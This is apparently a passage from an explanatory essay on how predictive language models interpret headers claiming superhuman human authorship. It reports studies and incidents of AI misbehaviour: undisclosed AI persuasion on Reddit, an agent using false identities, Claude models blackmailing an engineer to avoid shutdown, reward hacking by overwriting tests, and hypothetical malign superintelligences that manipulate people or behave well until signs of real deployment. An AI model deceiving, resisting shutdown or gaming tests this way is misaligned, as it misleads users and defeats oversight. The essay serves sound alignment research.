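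The independence assumption can also fail, which could make an AI author a plausible explanation again in fields where AI writing is mediocre. The language models tested by Chakrabarty and colleagues did especially badly at comparing human text with AI text, which fits earlier findings that such models favor AI writing. In one example, a model chose an AI paragraph over one by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature. The predictor relies on which authors get high scores, whether or not they deserve them, so if a rater with this bias produced the scores, a very high score for a story would be evidence of an AI author even if the story is no good.

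Quality scores are most reliable for formal proofs. If the score depends on Lean accepting a proof, the proof can't contain a gap, and the main remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what the title claims. A reliable score makes an overrated human document less likely, so an AI author or an exceptional human becomes more likely. Since AI systems are also strong in mathematics, better checking may push the predictor towards an AI author, the explanation the user most wanted to avoid.

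### Luck in return-conditioned learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns to choose actions that earn reward, ran into the same problem some years ago. In return-conditioned learning, a model trains on recorded episodes, each labelled with its return (the total reward it earned). The user then asks for a high return, and the model produces actions that tend to go with it. The return works like a quality score in a header.

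Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) showed in *You Can't Count on Luck* that this fails when the outcome depends partly on chance. For example, in a game with two moves, the safe move always earns 5 points, while the gamble earns 10 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise, so it averages 1. If the training data contains both moves, every episode with a return of 10 is a gamble that succeeded. A model asked for 10 points will therefore gamble and average 1 point, whereas if asked for 5 it would play safe and earn 5.

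To fix this, they grouped episodes by features that chance in the environment doesn't affect, and labeled each episode with the average return of its group. In this game, every gamble, including the lucky ones, would get the label 1, and the highest label would be 5. A developer could similarly average many independent ratings of each document. This would reduce the effect of individual raters' mistakes, but not of a mistake that all of them share.

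Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues examined when the simpler method is good enough in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022). They proved a limit on how far the model can fall short of the return the user asked for. Unless the environment is fully deterministic, the limit gets weaker as that return gets rarer in the data. It guarantees nothing for a return that never occurs, and the conjunction is such a request. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues took an approach closer to that of Paster's team in *Dichotomy of Control* (2022). They trained a model to condition on a summary of the future that leaves out whatever the agent can't control.

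### Keeping training metadata genuine

Developers can reduce labelling errors before training. Hubinger and colleagues advise committing in advance to make all metadata in the training data as genuine as they can, and making this as obvious to the model as possible. They hope the model will then never predict that someone mislabelled a document on purpose. They accept that it may still expect some accidental mistakes, and suggest adding more observations to the header to outweigh them. They say the commitment helps only if the model's camera covers training data and not prompts, because the header a user writes in a prompt is false.

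The measurements above suggest that a developer who promises not to falsify labels still can't promise that newspapers, reviewers and crowd workers told the truth. A capable predictor could estimate the error rate from what it has learned about those sources, whatever the developer intended.

A stricter rule would use the tag "human" only where there is strong evidence of human authorship, and "unknown" everywhere else. The simplest evidence is a reliable date before 2022, when AI systems wrote very little. This would make the tag extremely accurate, but it would change what the tag means. If every document tagged "human" in training dates from before 2022, the predictor should expect the next one to be that old too. An AI author is then very unlikely, but so is a correct proof of a conjecture that was still open years later, because someone would probably have noticed the proof. The best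 explanation would be that the proof is flawed and its quality score is too high.

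## Fiction, parody and invented prompts

When text is tagged as human but better than any human has written, its author could have made up the claim about its quality. A novelist might have a character write "the greatest proof in history" at the top of a page, or someone might post that phrase as a joke with no proof underneath.

### Claimed quality and assigned quality

The strength of this explanation depends on who supplies the number in the header. If the document's author does, they can put any number on a work of fiction, but if a separate rater supplies it after reading the document, the author has to fool the rater.

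We can add this to the worked example, which had 7 billion human documents. Humans wrote 7 documents above quality 6, and AI systems wrote 105 that were tagged as human. Suppose that one human document in a million, or 7,000 in total, is a story, joke or advertisement whose author claims a quality above 6. If the header just repeats what authors claim, and all 112 excellent documents come with the same claim, the predictor should assign a 98% probability to the claim being made up.

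Suppose a rater assigns the number and makes the same rare mistakes, one in 10 million, that produced the 700 overrated human documents earlier. Among the 7,000 documents with made-up claims, we would expect 0.0007 to be overrated, so hardly any of the overrated documents would be fiction of this kind.

But raters read the claims too, and some may believe them. If raters believed one made-up claim in 100, 70 of the 7,000 documents would score above 6, ten times the number of excellent human ones. A story can also earn a high score for its quality as fiction. If one scale covers every kind of document, the text that follows a score of 99.99 and the title of a proof could be a superb short story about a mathematician.

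A predictor has to infer from its training data what the number means. If a labelling process wrote every header, and high numbers in that position went with good documents, the predictor should treat the number as a label assigned by that process. This is harder if headers are ordinary readable text, because anyone writing a web page can type a line that looks like one. A reserved marker that can't appear in ordinary text would distinguish real headers from imitations.

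### Parodies and future dates

Hubinger and colleagues' example of an ambiguous title is "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)". A user might type it in the hope of getting a serious textbook. It would also be a great title for an April Fools' Day post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI alignment. The endorsements don't settle the matter, since a parodist can make them up along with the book. (More observations, such as the page still being there in May, would help.)

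Whether the predictor explains the text as a real textbook or a parody depends partly on which dates it considers. If it considers only documents that people could have written before its training data ends, a real definitive textbook is very unlikely, because the field didn't have one, and a parody is a much better guess. If it also considers later documents, a real textbook becomes possible. A user could therefore make a real textbook a more likely explanation by putting a future date in the header, but only if the predictor doesn't treat the date itself as a sign of fiction.

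Hubinger and colleagues tested this informally on text-davinci-002, an early GPT-3.5 model. They gave it excerpts from newspaper articles with different dates and asked it to judge whether they were authentic. The model often rejected an article dated after 2022 even though it had accepted the same article with an earlier date, including when the text had no obvious clues to when it was written.

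The results were inconsistent. The model sometimes rejected an article dated 2050 and accepted the same article dated 2100. It also accepted an article about snow in New York in July, and one about Democrats' success in the midterm elections dated to an odd-numbered year, when there are no midterms. So it wasn't comparing dates with contents very carefully, and it may have rejected future dates for some shallow reason. Hubinger and colleagues only weakly favour the interpretation that the model treated text about the future as fiction. An earlier version of their study used a future date, instead of the words "ARC Technical Report", in the demonstration where the model attempts a full solution to alignment. They removed the date because, after further tests, they were no longer confident that it had any effect.

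They also noticed that GPT-3.5 tended to write from the standpoint of the present even when told not to. For example, it used "today" for the actual present instead of the future date they had given. That fits a predictor that expects a present-day author imagining the future, but it also fits a model that had only learned how people use the word "today".

### The limits of flattery

Praise for a character in a prompt raises a similar problem. Users often put a description of a smart, honest assistant before their question. Nardo's forum post *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023) suggests that this works because, on the internet, replies are more likely to be correct when they come from people who have been described as smart and honest. So a particular kind of praise should improve answers only if the people who receive it do answer better.

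Nardo's example of excessive praise is Jane, who has an IQ of 9,000 and a computer with unlimited processing power, and is perfectly honest and benevolent. No truthful author would describe a real person this way, so Jane is probably a character in a story. Writers often call a character a genius and then have the character make stupid mistakes because the plot needs them. Jane should therefore give worse answers than a character whose praise is more believable.

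We can write this as a formula. Let f be the probability that the text is fiction, a the chance of a correct answer if it is not, and b the chance if it is. The overall chance of a correct answer is then

(1 − f) × a + f × b

Stronger praise raises a but also raises f. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose b is always 50%. Without praise, a is 75% and f is 5%, so the answer is correct 74% of the time. Modest praise raises a to 85% and leaves f at 5%, so the answer is correct 83% of the time. Extreme praise raises a to 99% but also raises f to 80%, so the answer is correct only 60% of the time.

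A user might try to fix this by adding that the story is "super-duper definitely 100% true and factual". Nardo argues that this fails because a fiction writer can type that sentence as easily as any other. Nardo cites the philosopher Jacques Derrida's line that there is no outside-text, meaning that even a preface or blurb is open to interpretation like the rest of the book.

That seems right for a sentence in an ordinary prompt. A header in the training data is different, because a labelling process wrote it without the document author's involvement. Whether the network relies as much on a header in a user's prompt depends on whether it treats that header as the output of the same process.

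Practical advice from the same period asked models for a level of ability that many human writers have. In *State of GPT* (2023), a talk for software developers, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy recommended asking explicitly for good performance, since models imitate training data of very mixed quality. One of his example prompts was "Pretend you have IQ 120". About one person in eleven has an IQ of at least 120, so such people write a great deal of ordinary nonfiction.

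### What expert personas do to answers

A persona is a role that a prompt assigns to a model, such as "You are an expert in biology". If Nardo's argument applies to trained models, believable personas should help. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 only weakly support this.

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, all with checkable answers. Expert personas improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Each extra level of education in the persona added 0.7 percentage points on average, and each extra level of specialisation added 0.8. The graduate-level persona did not fit the pattern for education, but a graduate degree is not such extreme praise that it would suggest fiction.

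The same team also tried details irrelevant to the task, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green". In the worst cases, these lowered accuracy by almost 30 points. Implausibility does not easily explain the drop, because many real people are called Gustavo and like green.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested 12 personas on six models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy was 71.6% with no persona, 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. Hu and colleagues think a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode, which interferes with recalling facts. Flattery may also stop helping beyond some point, but the long personas were both longer and more flattering, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

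Their results on open-ended tasks fit that idea. Another model scored the answers out of ten, and the long personas raised scores in five of eight categories, including a gain of 0.65 points for extracting information from a text. The five categories rewarded format and tone. Coding scores fell by 0.65. In two models with extra training on worked reasoning, any persona improved reasoning, coding and science, whatever expertise it described. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model is inferring who the author is.

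An expert persona can also make text sound better without making it more correct. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions with and without expert roles. A different model scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which used a role. With roles chosen to suit each question, the score for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55 and accuracy fell by 0.05. The answers with roles were also longer, and automatic judges tend to give longer answers higher scores, so length may explain some of the gain in depth.

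The effect of a persona depends a lot on the model. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), a "Professor" persona raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 12.8 points, and even the least helpful of the ten personas raised it by 8.1. The paper interprets this to mean that any persona pushed this small model to answer more carefully. Personas lowered the accuracy of some other models, and the choice of persona changed the frontier models' accuracy by at most 0.8 points.

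An older result comes closer to what Nardo describes. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023) compared personas by their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model. Models tended to answer more accurately when the prompt had lower perplexity, although the strength of the pattern varied between models. We would expect this if improbable descriptions suggested unreliable text. However, it is only a correlation, and a prompt can be improbable because of clumsy wording as well as extravagant praise.

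None of these experiments was designed to test a prompt that describes an expert better than any human. They suggest that ordinary praise does little for accuracy, but they don't show whether a claim of superhuman ability makes the answer worse. Most of the models had also learned to follow instructions, so they treat a persona partly as an instruction. For a pure predictor, the persona would only be evidence about the text, and extreme praise could have a larger effect.

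### When the header looks like a prompt

Another possible explanation is that the header never came from a real document. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if an observation is improbable enough, the most likely explanation may be that someone typed it to get a prediction out of a model. The training data almost certainly contains examples of people doing this. A line like "author: human, quality: 99.99", followed by the title of an open conjecture, is what a user hoping for a proof would type.

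A good prediction then continues the prompt. Under the title, the predictor might write "Give the complete proof. Do not skip any steps", because a person would continue that way. Karpathy's slides describe a simpler case, in which a base model often responds to a question with more questions because it is only completing a document, and many documents contain lists of questions. The predictor could also expect a language model's answer to follow the prompt, and it would then imitate an AI author even though the header specifies a human.

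One remedy is to make prompts indistinguishable from real observations. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training a second model to tell the two apart and using only the prompts it wrongly classifies as real. They doubt that this would work in the end, because some things are much easier to check than to produce. Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Finding the primes is extremely hard, but anyone with a computer can check a proposed pair by multiplying them. A real page from the future might contain the pair, but a user today can't put it in a prompt. For the same reason, a user who wants a breakthrough proof can't make the prompt more convincing by typing the first half of it.

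The other remedy aims to have the predictor write whatever would follow if the header were real, even if it identifies the header as a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues think a network could plausibly learn this, but they are quite uncertain. The answer depends on whether the network's camera covers only the training data or also the prompts that users type.

Even a camera that covers only the training data picks up some prompts, because people publish them online. The predictor could infer that the header comes from a database of prompts, and might then predict another header as the next line. Developers could reduce this risk by removing such databases before training. They have a commercial reason to address the problem, since a model that only makes prompts longer is useless. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect developers to solve it whether or not they care about safety.

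A header can also contradict itself or the facts. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a video in which objects subtly break the laws of physics, which a predictor might explain as a scene from an animated film or part of a simulated world run by an AI. A header that gives a 2026 date to a new proof by a mathematician who died in 1950 could suggest a novel or an alternative history. Adding details to a header can therefore make fiction more likely if the details don't fit together.

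### True input taken for fiction

Trained models sometimes reject real documents and true statements as fake. In the best-known recent case, Gemini 3 rejected the correct year. Google released the model on 18 November 2025, and Karpathy got access a day early. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* quotes his post on X: "The model refused to believe me that it is 2025". The model also suggested that he was trying to mislead it. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* gives the likely cause as training data that ended in 2024 and the lack of an internet connection at first. Once the model could search the web, it accepted the date and, as BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports, described itself as suffering from "temporal shock".

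Other users reported similar mistakes, with different explanations for the same kind of evidence:

- In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a newsletter writer describes asking Gemini 3 to edit nonfiction about recent events in AI. The model's written reasoning called it "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date".
- A user's post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, includes the model's review of a document that cited sources from January and March 2025. The review suggested that the document was a scenario set in the future, even though it also gave the current date as 3 April 2025.
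- In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, from the same forum, the model put dates in 2025 down to a fault in the user's system clock.

Fiction, a clock fault and a user trying to mislead the model correspond to three explanations for text tagged as human but better than any human has written: the text is fiction, the label is wrong, or the prompt is made up. In each case the model considered an explanation that a good predictor should consider, but gave it far too much weight. Developers release models after the training data ends, and people use them for months or years, so a calibrated predictor should expect to see a date a year after the data ends. These are anecdotes about models with a lot of training beyond prediction, so that later training could also be the cause. A commenter on *Gemini's hypothetical present*, for example, wonders whether the behaviour is a side effect of making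 the model resist malicious instructions hidden in text.

News can cause the same problem. In January 2026, Brian Barrett of *Wired* asked several chatbots about the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, after reliable outlets had reported it. As Marcus recounts in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, ChatGPT said it hadn't happened, and Perplexity attributed the claim to "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". Claude and Google's chatbot answered correctly, so a model can avoid the mistake, at least when it has access to current reports.

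Models also make the opposite mistake. When Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, several replied with misinformation. The Gemini cases suggest that a model might dismiss a real document of unprecedented quality as fiction, even with good evidence that it is real, but they don't show that trained models are too sceptical in general.

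### When fiction does harm

A predictor that explains the text as fiction or as part of a prompt usually just wastes the user's time. A parody is usually easy to recognise, and a longer prompt is clearly not a proof. Hubinger and colleagues class both problems as minor and think they are unlikely to lead to an existential catastrophe.

The problem is worse when the fiction looks sincere. A novelist whose hero proves a famous conjecture needs only a page that would convince most readers, with confident definitions, an impressive lemma and a remark that the remaining details are routine. A predictor imitating the novelist would write that page even if it could do better, and a user might take it for the model's best attempt. In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, expert roles made the answers seem more expert without making them more accurate, which suggests how this could happen. Luz de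 Araujo and colleagues also warn that expert personas may lead people to trust a model too much.

The harm depends on how easily the user can check the text. If the user asked for a proof in Lean, the software would reject a fictional one within minutes. There is no such test for advice about a rare disease or a plan for making an AI system safe, and someone might act on either before finding the flaw.

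The main conjecture in Nardo's post is that describing a character as perfectly good makes it easier to get the opposite, because strict rules in stories are often broken and spotless heroes usually have enemies. Only a deceitful character can behave well for a long time and then drop the act, so Nardo concludes that long conversations tend to end with the villain. The post cites Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which turned rude in some conversations and reportedly never became polite again.

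That conclusion is too strong for a calibrated predictor. Each line of good behaviour is slight evidence that the character is honest, and on average this balances the rare cases where the character drops the act. The villain will show up more often in longer texts, but never more often than the predictor's initial probability that the character was deceitful. A prompt can raise that initial probability, though. If it repeatedly states that the author is definitely human, it may read like the opening of a story about a machine posing as a human.

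## An AI author presented as a human

People and AI systems sometimes deliberately put a human name on AI work. They do this in three main ways.

The most common case is probably a person passing off an AI's work as their own. Students do this when they hand in a chatbot's essay, and the reviewers who used language models despite their conference's ban did it too. The AI only answered a request, and the person hid where the text came from.

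An AI can also pose as a person, for example by running an account under an invented name. Sometimes people set it up to do this, and sometimes it may do it in pursuit of another goal. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that an agent in one of its tests had used false identities.

An AI can also persuade a person to write what it wants. Hubinger and colleagues raise this possibility as an objection to removing all AI text from the training data, a proposal meant to teach the model never to predict an AI author. They point out that a malign superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people and with harmful aims, could manipulate humans into writing the text for it. The tag "human" would then be correct, since a person wrote every word. More accurate labels wouldn't help filter out such a document, although a predictor might still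 detect the AI's ideas in the person's prose.

### Why cleaner labels leave more hidden authors

In the worked example, AI documents got the human tag by accident ten times as often as by concealment. A careful developer would try to reduce these accidents, perhaps by fixing a faulty program or checking labels against records. These measures do little against someone who falsifies the records.

Suppose the developer cuts accidental human tags from 1 in 1,000 AI documents to 1 in 100,000, and concealment stays at 1 in 10,000. AI systems wrote about 95,000 documents with a quality above 6. Before the clean-up, 95 of these had the human tag by accident and 9.5 through concealment, and humans wrote another 6.9. Afterwards, accidents account for only 0.95, and the other two numbers stay the same. The total is about 17.4, of which 40% is human work and 55% is concealed AI work.

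| Rate of accidents | Human author | AI, tagged by accident | AI, origin concealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 85% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 27% | 37% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40% | 5% | 55% |
| None | 42% | 0% | 58% |

So the clean-up makes an AI author less likely overall, but it makes a concealed AI author about six times as likely, even though there is no new concealment. Only one AI document in 10,000 has a hidden origin, but when accidents are rare, those are nearly all of the AI documents that still have the human tag (ten out of every eleven in the third row).

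Even with no accidents at all, a human author is only 42% likely, the same limit as with extra header entries.

Whether the user is safer after the clean-up depends on who the hidden authors are. A document mislabelled by accident comes from an ordinary AI author, which could also be harmful. Assuming human authors are harmless, the clean-up raises the overall chance of a harmful author if hidden AI authors are more than about 1.7 times as likely to be harmful as AI authors in general.

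Concealment may also be more common among high-quality documents than the example assumes. If everyone who hid an AI's authorship first picked the best of ten drafts, there would be about 95 concealed documents above quality 6. The probability of a human author would then fall back to 7%, even with the cleaner labels. A rate of 1 in 10,000 may also be far too low for some kinds of text, given how many reviewers admitted to breaking the ban. At 1 in 100, the probability of a human author would be below 1%.

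### Lazy students and deceptive systems

A student who submits a chatbot's essay as their own wants a grade, and the chatbot had no plan to influence the teacher, so if the predictor imitates that essay, the user gets an ordinary AI essay. A deceptive AI system hides its authorship so that people will trust text it chose to influence them. If the predictor imitates that system, the user might get a convincing plan with a harmful flaw.

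A very high requested quality score makes it less likely that the text is an AI's essay handed in by a lazy student, because a teacher would be suspicious of an essay better than any human has written. But a deceptive system isn't the only alternative. Someone who wants to be famous for solving an open conjecture would be happy to claim an AI's proof, and that person needn't be any more dangerous than the student.

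The score matters more if the systems that hide themselves are also unusually capable. Suppose that, with the cleaner labels, only one concealed document in 1,000 comes from a system that hid its own authorship, or 300 documents out of 10 billion. If these systems write no better than other AI systems, a document with the human tag and a quality above 6 has about a 0.05% probability of coming from one of them. If their average quality is 4 instead of 2, about 7 of the 300 documents are above 6, and the probability rises to 28%. Both figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured how capable self-concealing systems are.

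### Undisclosed AI on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters can award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there without telling anyone. The accounts posed as people, including a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

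The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* reported that AI-written comments won deltas three to six times as often as human comments did. About 18% of the comments tailored to the poster won a delta, as did 17% of the untailored ones, compared with about 3% of human comments. For the tailored comments, a second model guessed the poster's age, gender, politics and other traits from their earlier posts. The paper also reported that no user had suggested an AI might be behind the accounts.

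The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. They objected that users had not consented, that the forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without consulting their ethics commission again. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish the paper.

The study's comparison with people is less reliable because the researchers randomly assigned posts to different kinds of AI comment, but not to AI or human replies. Some of the anonymous posters could have been bots, and a delta may not reflect a lasting change of mind. The invented life stories also make it hard to tell how much of the AI's success came from its arguments.

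A quality score based on deltas would have ranked many of these comments near the top, and they appeared to be written by humans. A concealed AI author could enter a training set with a high score in this way. But people designed the deception, and the researchers said they had checked each comment before posting it. The experiment is therefore evidence about people secretly using an AI, and only weak evidence about AIs that hide on their own initiative.

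### Catching engines in human chess

Chess tournament organisers have dealt with this problem for years. Every game is credited to two human players, but a phone can play better than the world champion. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an International Master, developed a statistical test to detect players who secretly use an engine.

Regan's test starts from a player's rating, which is based on past results. An engine evaluates the possible moves in each position, and a model fitted to many earlier games estimates how likely a player with that rating is to choose each one. Regan uses these probabilities to calculate how often the player would be expected to agree with the engine and how large their mistakes would be. He then compares this with what the player did and expresses the difference in standard deviations.

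FIDE, the international chess federation, has used a threshold of about 4.25 standard deviations when there is no other evidence of cheating. An honest player should exceed this by luck about once in 93,000 tests. The threshold has to be very high because few players cheat. Regan estimates that roughly 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000 do so in face-to-face events.

To see the effect of this prior, suppose 100 out of a million players cheat and the test catches all of them. With a threshold of 4.25, about 11 honest players also fail, so 90% of those who fail are cheats. With a threshold of 3, about 1,350 honest players fail, and only 7% of those who fail are cheats. But if one player in 100 cheated, 88% of those who failed at a threshold of 3 would be cheats.

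Regan can use a player's rating, which measures how well one particular person plays. A predictor given text tagged as human but better than any human has written has no such measure, because the tag "human" could refer to anybody, including someone better than all the authors in the training data.

A careful cheat can still escape the test. A grandmaster who consults an engine for only two critical moves in a game might win more often and still score well below the threshold. The test mostly catches players who copied the engine a lot. Similarly, a developer who searches for hidden AI documents will probably find the clumsily hidden ones first, so a disproportionate share of those that keep their human tags will come from skilful concealers.

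### What a hidden AI author would be like

A predictor that infers a concealed AI author has to imitate that author using what it has learned about AI systems. Its training data contains a huge number of documents by real AI systems, most of them probably harmless and rather dull. It also contains stories, essays and research about AI systems that lie, seek power or resist being shut down. The documents by real systems should influence its imitation of an average AI author much more. But few or no documents are by an AI that writes better than any human, so to imitate one, the predictor has to rely more on what people have imagined.

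Inferring that an AI wrote the text could lead the predictor to give the author a worse character. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Hubinger noted in 2025 that misbehaviour may become much worse once models classify themselves as superhuman AIs, because what they learned about such AIs in pretraining looks far more negative.

Several experiments have tested a related idea, that text about badly behaved AI makes a model behave worse when it plays an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means pursuing aims the developers didn't intend.

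Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, varying only the text about AI. The first model got ordinary web text, and the second got web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two got ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced choices such as whether to deceive their developers. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

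The researchers then cast each model as an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. They wrote synthetic documents about only some of these scenarios, to test whether any effect would carry over to the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Scenarios in the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
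| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about badly behaved AI had a small effect. The documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger one, and only that effect carried over. Random guessing would score 50%, so it is hard to tell how much of the 45% and 51% reflects bad expectations about AI and how much is guessing. These are also small models answering simple questions, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat each training run.

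Some of the effect remained after further training as an assistant. When prompted to behave well, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI. Oddly, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. They trained models on documents claiming that Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, often reward hacks. The documents contained no demonstrations. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1%, while documents claiming that Claude never reward hacks lowered it to 3.5%. One of the other models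 showed no increase. Realistic training afterwards removed almost all of the increase in the worst behaviours, such as overwriting the tests that grade a program. The team described the work as preliminary.

The effect may also be too narrow to matter much. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on some of the documents by Tice and colleagues, and then on reasoning tasks. On the original multiple-choice questions, the documents had the expected effects, though smaller ones. In most conversation tests, the models trained on documents about good AI and bad AI behaved similarly, and both behaved at least as well as a model trained on neither. All three had about the same average score in tests where they acted as agents. The researchers suggest that any text about AI misbehaviour may help a model learn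 from later training what to avoid.

Anthropic's researchers think expectations from pretraining were largely responsible for one serious failure. In a fictional test, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teaching Claude Why* that safety training had not covered such situations. They think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. In a related test, the model misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's intended values and on stories about admirable AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

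A hidden AI author has no name that ties it to a carefully trained character. If the predictor has no other specific information about the author, it may fall back on a general idea of how a powerful AI behaves.

Some people doubt that pretraining text has much effect on a model's behaviour. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that the effect usually requires very prominent text and little later training against the behaviour. The group has a stake in this because it writes scenarios about AI. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who studies the effect, called it "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, although he thinks the mechanism is probably real. The point about later training is less reassuring for a base model, which hasn't had any.

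All of these experiments presented the model openly as an AI, whereas a concealed AI author's text is tagged as human. Concealment could itself make the predictor expect worse behaviour. An AI that chose to pose as a person has already deceived someone, so it is more likely than an average AI to deceive again.

Trained networks seem to generalise from one bad act to a bad character. A model trained on one narrow kind of misbehaviour starts to misbehave in other ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The evidence is mixed on whether text can prevent this. *Alignment midtraining for animals* cites an Anthropic study in which documents separating reward hacking from bad behaviour in general eliminated the effect. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), similar documents gave a model the belief that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned, but did not prevent emergent misalignment.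 Training prompts that presented the hacking as acceptable worked much better.

### A malign superintelligence as the author

Hubinger and colleagues worry most that the hidden author is a malign superintelligence writing to manipulate whoever reads the predictor's output. In their example, a user asks for a full solution to the alignment problem, dated one year from now. People are very unlikely to find one that soon, so the predictor may infer that a deceptive AI wrote the supposed solution.

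A predictor can explain text this way even if no such AI exists. It should give some probability to one existing, even if its training data contains no examples, and should raise that probability when a user asks for something that people are unlikely to produce alone. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that we should expect predictors to imitate malign superintelligences before any exist. They also think a poor imitation could be dangerous. It would be unwise to trust the advice of a human researcher who was trying their best to act as a malign superintelligence would, even though the researcher has only human abilities.

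A superintelligence might also arrange the predictor's inputs. If it could anticipate what users would put in their headers, it could publish a matching document with a human tag, a high score and convincing endorsements. The chance of the predictor seeing such a header would then be close to 1 if the AI existed, however unlikely it would be without the AI.

Let m be the predictor's initial probability that such an AI exists and arranges the observation, and let p be the probability of the observation if it doesn't. When both are small, the probability that the AI is responsible is about

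m / (m + p)

If m is one in a billion and p is one in a million, the result is 0.1%. If p is one in 10 billion, the result is 91%. As with the biased police line-up, more evidence of a human author can make a human author less likely, because the AI could arrange that evidence too. This limits how improbable a request can safely be.

Hubinger and colleagues extend this idea to what they call anthropic capture. A predictor might suspect that its training data comes from a simulation, perhaps one that a future AI runs to influence predictors. Whoever runs the simulation can decide what happens next in it, so the predictor might output whatever it expects them to choose. Improbable observations, such as a lucky number from a random number generator, would strengthen the suspicion because they are easy to arrange in a simulation.

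A better header can't rule this out, since the same header could appear in the simulation. Hubinger and colleagues would prefer a predictor whose camera covers only its actual training data, so that it never predicts what a simulated camera would record. Training might produce such a predictor by default, because the simulation hypothesis doesn't help a model predict its training text. But if a network searches very broadly for explanations of its data, that search would include the hypothesis anyway. Hubinger and colleagues think ruling it out with confidence will probably require inspecting the network's internals.

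*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a forum post written under Hubinger's guidance, considers whether a character in the predictor's output could work out its own situation. Such a character might behave well until it found a sign that it was in real use, such as the prime factors of RSA-2048, and then act on its actual aims. The post leaves open how likely this is, noting that people often discuss whether they live in a simulation but that the idea has little effect on what they do.

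All of these arguments depend on m, which may be negligible. The same post emphasises that predictors predict likely events rather than extreme ones. If a user asks for a lot of paperclips, the predictor should describe someone buying them in a shop, not an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Hubinger and colleagues add that a predictor might attribute surprisingly good research to the whole field being further along than we thought, which would limit how strange its explanations become. But they think uncertainty about what other AI companies have built could be enough to make a powerful hidden AI quite probable.

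When a document has the human tag and a very high score, the possibility of ordinary mistakes makes it less likely that a malign superintelligence wrote it. In the earlier example with an imperfect rater, 812 of the 10 billion documents had the human tag and a score above 6, including 700 ordinary human documents that the rater had overrated. Suppose the predictor assigns a one-in-a-million probability to the existence of a malign superintelligence that would plant 1,000 more documents like these. On average, that adds 0.001 documents to the 812, so the chance that the superintelligence wrote a given document in this group is about one in 800,000.

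A perfect rater and the cleaner labels would leave only about 17 of the 812 documents. The same superintelligence would then be nearly 50 times as likely to be the author, though the chance would still be only about one in 17,000.

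## A real and exceptional human author

The user wants the predictor to infer that a real person wrote the document and that it is better than anything people had written before. In the worked example, this explanation had a probability of only 6% for documents above quality 6. That low figure comes mainly from the assumption that human quality follows a normal distribution, in which only about one document in a billion is that good.

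### A heavier human tail

Suppose that human quality has a power-law tail instead. As before, 0.135% of human documents are better than 3, but beyond 3 the share falls with the cube of quality:

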